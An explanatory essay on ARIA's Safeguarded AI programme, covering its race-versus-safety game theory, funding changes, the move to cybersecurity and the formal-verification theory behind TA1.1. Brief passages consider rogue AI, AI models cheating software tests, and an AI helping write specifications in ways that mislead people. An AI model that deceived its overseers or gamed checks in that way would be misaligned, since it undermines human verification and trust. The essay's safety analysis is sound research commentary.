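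- If a mainstream player wins without an accident, the loser gets 0.10. If a safe player wins, the loser gets at least 99% of what the winner gets, because Dalrymple assumed that a safe developer would share.
- Safe AI delivers 16.9% of mainstream AI's value for 10 years and all of it afterwards. At a discount rate of 5.33% a year, the first 10 years make up about 41% of the total value, so safe AI is worth 0.169 × 0.41 + 0.59, or about 0.66.

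If both players choose safety, each gets about 0.66. If only one does, the player who chooses mainstream AI wins 95% of the time and then avoids an accident half the time, which is worth 0.475. The cases where the safe player wins and shares add about 0.03, for a total of 0.51. The player who chose safety gets only 0.08. If both choose mainstream AI, each averages 0.55 when there is no accident, or about 0.28 overall.

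| A player's payoff | Partner is safe | Partner is mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player is mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing alone. If the other player chooses safety, a player gets 0.66 by choosing safety too and 0.51 by choosing mainstream. If the other player chooses mainstream, a player gets 0.28 by choosing mainstream too and 0.08 by choosing safety. The game therefore has an equilibrium where both choose safety and another where both choose mainstream. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

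Both players prefer the safe equilibrium, but they may not reach it. With these payoffs, a player should choose safety only if they are at least 57% confident that the other will too. Dalrymple's partial answer was TA1, whose open tools were meant to let rivals check the certificates of each other's AI systems. The tools would help players who had already agreed on rules, but somebody would still have to get them to agree.

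The result depends most on the 50% accident risk. With the other numbers unchanged, both players choosing safe AI is an equilibrium only if that risk is above about 34%. Choosing safe AI when the other player does not is better only above about 93%. Dalrymple chose 50% as a "minimally confident" value, halfway between certain disaster and certain success, so it represents ignorance rather than an estimate from evidence. His later view that the chance of catastrophe is below 5% concerns a slightly different quantity, but it is close enough to test. At 5%, a player whose partner is safe has an expected payoff of about 0.94 from defecting and 0.66 from staying safe, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player then does better with mainstream AI whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were safe.

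The 10-year length of the restrictions matters too. With 16.9% of the value kept, mutual safety stops being an equilibrium if they last longer than about 17 years. Dalrymple thought that most people in 2024 expected the restrictions to last something like 30 years and keep 3% of the value. On those numbers, mutual safety gives each player only 0.23, less than the 0.28 from racing, so neither would even want an agreement.

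In the model, the 16.9% matters very little, and finishing quickly matters more. Over 10 years, the safe pair would be an equilibrium even if safe AI delivered nothing in that time, because the payoff is 0.59 for staying safe and 0.50 for defecting. This fits awkwardly with the programme's decision to have two of its three technical areas prove economic value. Early profits might still matter in practice, since governments and investors rarely wait a decade for a return.

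### Why ARIA cancelled the original TA2

ARIA planned to give the original TA2 £18m of the programme's £59m, in a single award. In April 2025 it offered up to five teams a share of £1m to write full proposals. The winner had to be a British non-profit with excellent security, a board devoted to the public interest, and at least £3.6m from other funders. Neither for-profit companies nor universities could host the work themselves. ARIA warned that it might not choose a winner.

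ARIA stopped the competition before choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable to him, because ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the skills it was meant to develop. He told colleagues he would probably fund no one. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and the £18m went to TA1.

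The cancellation was a good decision for proof search, given how quickly AI has improved at formal proofs. It is less clear that commercial progress replaces the rest of the original TA2. Dalrymple had promised sceptics a demonstration that a certified controller can outperform an uncertified one, and a model's skill at mathematics doesn't show that. The cancellation also ended the plan to develop these dual-use skills inside a specially governed non-profit, so the developers of frontier models now decide how to control them.

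Dalrymple's new plan was to extend TA1 beyond physical control systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents, and to let AI companies train their models on its problems. A proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of software tests, because a proof must hold in every case, not only the cases somebody thought to test.

### From agreement to resilience

ARIA changed the original TA3 next. It had funded nine teams in the area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how those chains operate. ARIA let the existing projects run to their planned end but cancelled the follow-up call for applications in physical systems and moved the area's main focus to cybersecurity.

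The original TA3 was meant to demonstrate the gatekeeper as a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense if developers might keep the riskiest models from the public, but ARIA concluded that AI progress had falsified this hypothesis. A gatekeeper controls only the systems that go through it, so it offers little protection when anyone can use a comparable model directly.

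Between the November interview and May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had been Safeguarded AI's Technical Specialist since before the programme began, took over from Dalrymple as Programme Director. Dalrymple stayed on as Technical Advisor. ARIA said the change did not affect the contracts, funding or objectives of TA1's Creators.

Ammann's thesis, which ARIA published in May 2026, renumbered the programme's areas. TA1 became Tooling, the original TA2 disappeared, and the original TA3 became the new TA2, Applications, which also covers software-only systems. She judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely and turned instead to societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and failures.

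Resilience was already part of the 2024 thesis, in which Dalrymple hoped that certified systems would make civilisation less vulnerable to rogue AI. Its great advantage is that it needs no agreement. A water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected whatever its rivals or other countries do, so it does not face the stag hunt. But a firewall limits the damage a dangerous AI can do without making the AI itself safer. The programme now puts more of its effort into certifying what powerful AI systems produce, whereas the 2023 beliefs were that the systems themselves should be certified.

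Ammann is mainly concerned that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. She cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The new TA1 would let many agents work on proofs in parallel, each with its own copy of a shared database that can reject any new entry without a valid proof. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. TA1.3 would develop ways to show them edge cases and hidden assumptions, and TA1.4 would study who should decide what risks are acceptable.

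The plan still depends on the AI being fairly well behaved. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can catch an invalid proof, but an AI that helps people write the specification can mislead them in subtler ways.

### Starting with cybersecurity

Software suits the approach better than most of the original applications. Engineers can describe what a program should do, and the machine it runs on, far more completely than they can describe an epidemic, so they need much less of the ambitious world-modelling in the third belief. DARPA's HACMS programme, which ARIA's chief executive Kathleen Fisher led, is a good precedent. It put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attempts to break in. But the effort of proving a system correct grew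 steeply with its size, which Ammann is betting that AI can change.

ARIA opened its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. By autumn it had committed £22m to eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA essay, compares the larger goal to the worldwide effort to fix computers before the year 2000. Teams work in eight-week sprints so they can raise their ambitions as AI improves.

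The call also brought back red-teaming, which Dalrymple had rejected as a basis for trusting an AI model because attackers cannot try everything. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice for the call, "blue teams" would receive £2.5m to £3.5m each to build verified software, and a red team would receive £2m to £3m to attack it with AI tools. Red-teaming makes more sense alongside a proof because the red team can look for attacks that the proof's assumptions left out. ARIA requires blue teams to state these assumptions and the threats that their proofs cover.

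## What TA1.1 was asked to produce, and why it came first

ARIA began with theory because almost everything else in the 2024 plan needed it. Without a language for describing a power grid and stating what counts as harm, nobody could write the specification that a gatekeeper checks. In the TA1.1 call of April 2024, ARIA wrote that "the bulk of our programme thesis" depended on progress towards TA1.1's objectives.

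Theory was also cheap to try. ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year and planned about £1.9m for a second, together less than a tenth of the programme's £59m. If a common language had proved unworkable, ARIA could have found out before spending the rest.

In February 2025, ARIA opened a £14.2m call for teams to turn the language into software and build interfaces for it, a month before it planned to decide whether to fund a second phase of theory. Those teams faced a review after 12 months, which limited the risk of starting early.

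It is also unclear what would have counted as a lack of traction. ARIA planned to survey Creators confidentially about whose work they were using. The answers would be a rough substitute for each project's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much one member adds to a group's result. Such a survey can show that mathematicians find each other's work useful, but not that the work can describe a power grid. Once ARIA had application problems, it hoped to count how many each method could handle, but it called such measures speculative.

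### One language for models and proofs

ARIA wanted one language, or a few compatible ones, in which people and, later, AI systems could write world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. The syntax would define how to build large expressions from small ones. The formal semantics would give every expression an exact mathematical meaning, so that two programs could not interpret the same model differently.

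Dalrymple asked for a "meta-ontology", a framework in which experts can define their own kinds of model and connect them, because he did not want to fix in advance what kinds of thing the language could describe. In ARIA's 2024 thesis he cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that the world is too complex for people to build their own simple pictures of it into AI. The call listed more than 20 kinds of model to cover, including differential equations, which describe continuous change, such as changes in the current in a cable, and Petri nets, which can track goods moving through a warehouse.

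ARIA wanted models to combine in three ways. A model of the hot-water tank can switch between modes, such as a working heater and a broken one. It can run alongside a model of the pipes if both models have the same flow of water between the tank and the pipes. And a weather model can supply the temperature of the cold water coming in.

The language also had to express how models relate to each other. A detailed model is often too complicated to prove anything about directly, but a proof about a simpler model also applies to the detailed one if the simpler model allows everything the detailed one does. People therefore need a way to state and check that relationship.

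Most of the claims to be proved have the form "if A is true now, the probability that B is true at some later time lies between two limits." For systems that involve chance, one suitable certificate is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. If this quantity is never negative, starts at 1, and is at least 10,000 in every unsafe state, then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most one in 10,000. Other certificates suit other systems, so ARIA asked for a language that could support at least two kinds of certificate and leave room for more.

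ARIA also wanted to handle neural networks of about 100 million parameters without treating them as black boxes, because a proof may need to use a network's internal structure. Finally, it asked for version control that would limit the work each change caused. If an engineer fits a more powerful heater, the tank needs a new proof, but a proof about the pipes should remain valid as long as the water stays below 60°C.

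All of this was to go into a single "dissertation-length" document. ARIA planned to choose one Creator as the document's lead author at the end of the first phase.

### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

Dalrymple's example specification, the limit of one in 10,000 on harm from an AI controller, shows why the language needed to be so rich. In ARIA's 2024 thesis it is a formula, which in words reads:

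*P(someone is harmed with the AI controller running, and the same person is unharmed if the controller does nothing) < 1/10,000*

Checking it amounts to running the world model twice with the same weather, faults and other chance events, once with the AI controller acting and once with it doing nothing. The specification counts the cases in which at least one person is harmed only in the run where the controller acts. Statistics about past accidents cannot settle this, because they do not show what would have happened otherwise. The model therefore has to represent causes, and ARIA warned applicants that it was unlikely to fund approaches that fitted badly with causal or probabilistic modelling.

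A controller that does nothing always satisfies the formula, so the formula must be paired with a specification of what the controller should achieve. The choice of baseline matters even more. If doing nothing on a power grid would cause a blackout that harms hospital patients, the formula ignores any harm the controller does to those patients. The formula therefore suits a controller added to a system that already works reasonably well.

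As a toy example, suppose the limit applies to each day of operation. The controller misreads a sensor on between 1 and 3 days in 10,000, and engineers cannot narrow the range. A misreading causes this kind of harm 20% of the time. At worst, the daily chance of harm is 20% of 3 in 10,000, or 0.6 in 10,000, so the controller passes. If the range extended to 6 days in 10,000, the worst case would be 1.2 in 10,000, and the controller would fail.

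The 20% is an ordinary probability. The rate of misreading is an unknown probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. A language that had only ordinary probabilities would force the engineers to pick a single rate. If they treated every rate from 1 to 6 in 10,000 as equally likely, the average would be 3.5, the chance of harm would come out at 0.7 in 10,000, and the controller would pass although it may well be unsafe. In a language that had only possibilities, every controller would fail, because harm is possible. The guarantee needs both probabilities and possibilities, and ARIA suggested sets of probability distributions as a starting point.

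Someone still has to choose the period that the risk limit covers. A daily chance of harm of 0.6 in 10,000 adds up to about 2% over a year, roughly 200 times a yearly limit of one in 10,000.

Combining the two kinds of uncertainty is harder than the toy case suggests. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and an unknown process also picks heads or tails. If the process picks before the toss, the chance of a match is 50%. If it picks afterwards, it might copy the coin or pick the opposite, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. With the usual mathematics, listing the two steps of a model in a different order can change the answer, even when neither step is meant to affect the other. That makes it hard to assemble models from parts.

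ARIA's 2024 thesis lists this among the open questions from a December 2023 workshop and suggests naming the variables as a possible solution. Jack Liell-Cock and Sam Staton, who both work on TA1.1, developed an idea of this kind in *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024). They name each unknown choice and track which parts of the model depend on it, so the order no longer matters.

Some evidence suggests that the underlying mathematics is natural and not just a quirk of Dalrymple's plan. According to the thesis, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, working on AI safety, arrived at much the same structure as a separate group studying the theory of programming.

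### Which requirements follow from the beliefs

Each of the three beliefs is a reason for part of this list. The belief that AI could threaten civilisation led ARIA to recommend certifying cyber-physical systems, and a certificate for such a system has to limit harm to people, not just errors in a program's output. The belief in proof over testing is a reason to want certificates that a small program can check. The belief in comprehensive, auditable models is a reason to want models that connect to each other, since no single team could write or check a model of everything.

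ARIA's most ambitious goal for that last idea was a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A worldwide network of AI systems would use the model to make sure that no AI, including those in the network, took an action that was too dangerous.

Other requirements don't follow from the beliefs. ARIA insisted on open licences for text and software and a pledge not to use patents aggressively, partly so that rivals could check each other's certificates, a reason that comes from the thesis's game theory. The beliefs don't require a common language either, because engineers could verify a water tank with one tool and a power grid with another. They would need a common language only where one model affects another.

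The clearest addition is category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and largely ignores what they are made of. Its string diagrams look like circuit diagrams, with boxes for processes and wires for what passes between them. ARIA said it was open to other methods, but about seven of the 11 themes it welcomed in the call came from category theory.

The mathematician John Baez guessed at the reason in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025). He suggested that software based on general, abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Ammann argued more fully in ARIA's 2026 thesis that circuits, Petri nets and the structure of computer programs are all diagrams in the category theorist's sense, so one framework can represent them all. She calls this a "bet", which seems right, because her argument shows that category theory could do the job but not that it is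 the best choice.

The belief in auditable models even counts slightly against using category theory, because very few power engineers know any. ARIA saw this problem and offered to fund people who make mathematics videos and tutorials. A better solution may be to let users work without seeing the mathematics, just as most people query databases without having studied the theory behind them.

ARIA itself compared TA1.1's task to the development of the relational model, which Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in 1970. The model represents data as tables, with a small set of operations for combining them. It let users request data without knowing how the computer had stored it, and the query language SQL grew out of it. ARIA hoped that TA1.1 might do the same for uncertain knowledge, in fields from climate modelling to insurance.

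This states the ambition clearly but is optimistic as a forecast. Codd's model succeeded partly because it was so restrictive, requiring everything to be a table, whereas ARIA wanted to accommodate more than 20 kinds of model. Codd's idea also had more time. The first commercial SQL database went on sale in 1979, nine years after his paper, while Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027.

### The 22 projects

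ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards and ended up with 22 projects. If they shared the full £3.5m, they received an average of about £160,000 each. ARIA's published descriptions suggest three rough groups, though several projects would fit in more than one. The last column uses ARIA's project labels from August 2026.

| Approach | Examples | Projects | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and connecting models | Petri nets that switch modes; choosing the right level of detail for a model | 8 | 7 |
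| Probability and other uncertainty | Kosoy's learning theory; Staton's categorical probability | 6 | 3 |
| Specifications and proofs | Supermartingale certificates; rules for communication between programs | 8 | 5 |

In the proofs group, Mirco Giacobbe's team wants to extend supermartingale certificates to temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "every alarm is eventually followed by a shutdown". Radu Calinescu's team at York is working on a framework for building models that combine several kinds of uncertainty, verifying them, and updating them with data.

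The result that is easiest to link to safety is *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), by two Creators in the group that works on connecting models. A Lyapunov function is a number, calculated from a system's state, that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Finding one proves that the system is stable, but this is hard for a large system. Capucci and Myers instead combine Lyapunov functions for the system's parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the proof for each part assumes that neighbouring parts behave in certain ways, and shows that the part itself behaves in a way that its neighbours' proofs can assume.

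For example, suppose two rooms share a wall and each has its own thermostat. If one room stays within some number of degrees of its target, the other is guaranteed to settle to within half that number of its own target. If both rooms start within 4°C, both will get within 2°C, then 1°C, and so on towards their targets. If the guarantee were only one and a half times the neighbour's error, the argument would fail, although each room might still be stable when its neighbour was steady.

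This result bears directly on another question from the December 2023 workshop, whether safety proofs for the parts of a system can be combined into a proof for the whole. It answers the question only in part, because stability is not the same as safety, but it is the kind of result TA1.1 needed.

Other recent work is further from applications. Myers and Sophie Libkind developed the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS, which describes how systems plug together and how one system can stand in for another. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, gives a cleaner mathematical account of that theory and its predecessors. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) extends this line of theory to systems with chance and unknown choices, which any limit like one in 10,000 will need. These papers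 strengthen the foundations, but they don't yet show whether a grid engineer could use the result.

### From many approaches to one

ARIA planned to explore widely in the first phase and concentrate on one solution in the second. DOTS became the leading candidate early. By February 2025, about seven months after ARIA had been due to choose the Creators, Corfield (2025), in *Category-theoretic systems theory*, described it as central to the programme's approach. Libkind now co-leads TA1.1 with Myers, according to *Sophie Libkind*, her profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme.

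In November 2025, Baez described the consequences in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* on Azimuth. Dalrymple had separated all but a few teams from the main project and left them free to work on whatever they liked. Combining all their formalisms, which had been Myers's task, would have been a huge job. The main project now consisted of software for programming with category theory, DOTS, and some example applications. Baez was watching from outside and apologised for any errors, but his account fits the other evidence.

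ARIA still marked 15 of the 22 projects as active in August 2026, nearly a year after the first phase was due to end, so a second phase did take place in some form. ARIA seems to have skipped the open competition it had promised for new applicants, since its archive lists only the original TA1.1 call. It is unclear whether the second phase cost the planned £1.9m, especially as ARIA moved £18m into TA1 in November 2025.

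The labels "active" and "closed" are a poor guide to whose work matters most. An active project may be one that Dalrymple set free, and Jade Master's project is closed even though Baez expected Master to build one of the main example applications.

It is less clear whether the single document has come out. Baez reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026, and The Cognitive Revolution still gave that due date in July. In August ARIA still called the document its "intended output". ARIA's programme page did not mention it in November, so it may be late, or it may have come out with little notice.

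Even on schedule, it would have arrived about 15 months after the software teams were due to start. Those teams could get their requirements directly from the Creators, and some of the software exists in an early form. One piece is Kolm, a decentralised database of proofs designed to work with the widely used proof assistant Lean. The Cognitive Revolution reported that usable tools were on track for the end of 2027.

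### Writing for AI agents

In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann kept nearly all of TA1.1's technical aims. The language should still cover many kinds of model, combine known and unknown probabilities, and include neural networks, certificates and version control. Specifications can still compare harm with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The figure of one in 10,000 and the worldwide network of safeguarding AIs are gone. The planned output is now a "reference definition" of the languages, with a library of results about combining models.

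The programme and its range of uses have both widened, and Ammann's list of possible applications now includes compilers, cryptography, computer chips and merging health records.

The intended users have changed even more. In 2024 ARIA was designing for teams of people "and, later, AI systems", and it put short descriptions, which suit human auditors, ahead of low computing requirements. Ammann repeats the comparison with Codd but now expects AI agents to be the heaviest users. She wants models that agents can reason about efficiently, stored as structured objects instead of text files.

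This makes it more plausible that anyone will use the language. AI agents can learn an unfamiliar notation far faster than engineers, so the obscurity of category theory matters less. But people still have to audit the assumptions, a problem Ammann leaves mainly to TA1.3.

The rest of the programme also depends less on TA1.1 than it did in 2024. Ammann describes TA1 as a set of long-term bets, while the new TA2 applies methods that already work, so a delay in the theory would now do much less damage. Such a delay would matter again if ARIA returned to power grids or medical devices, which combine software, chance and continuous physics in one system.
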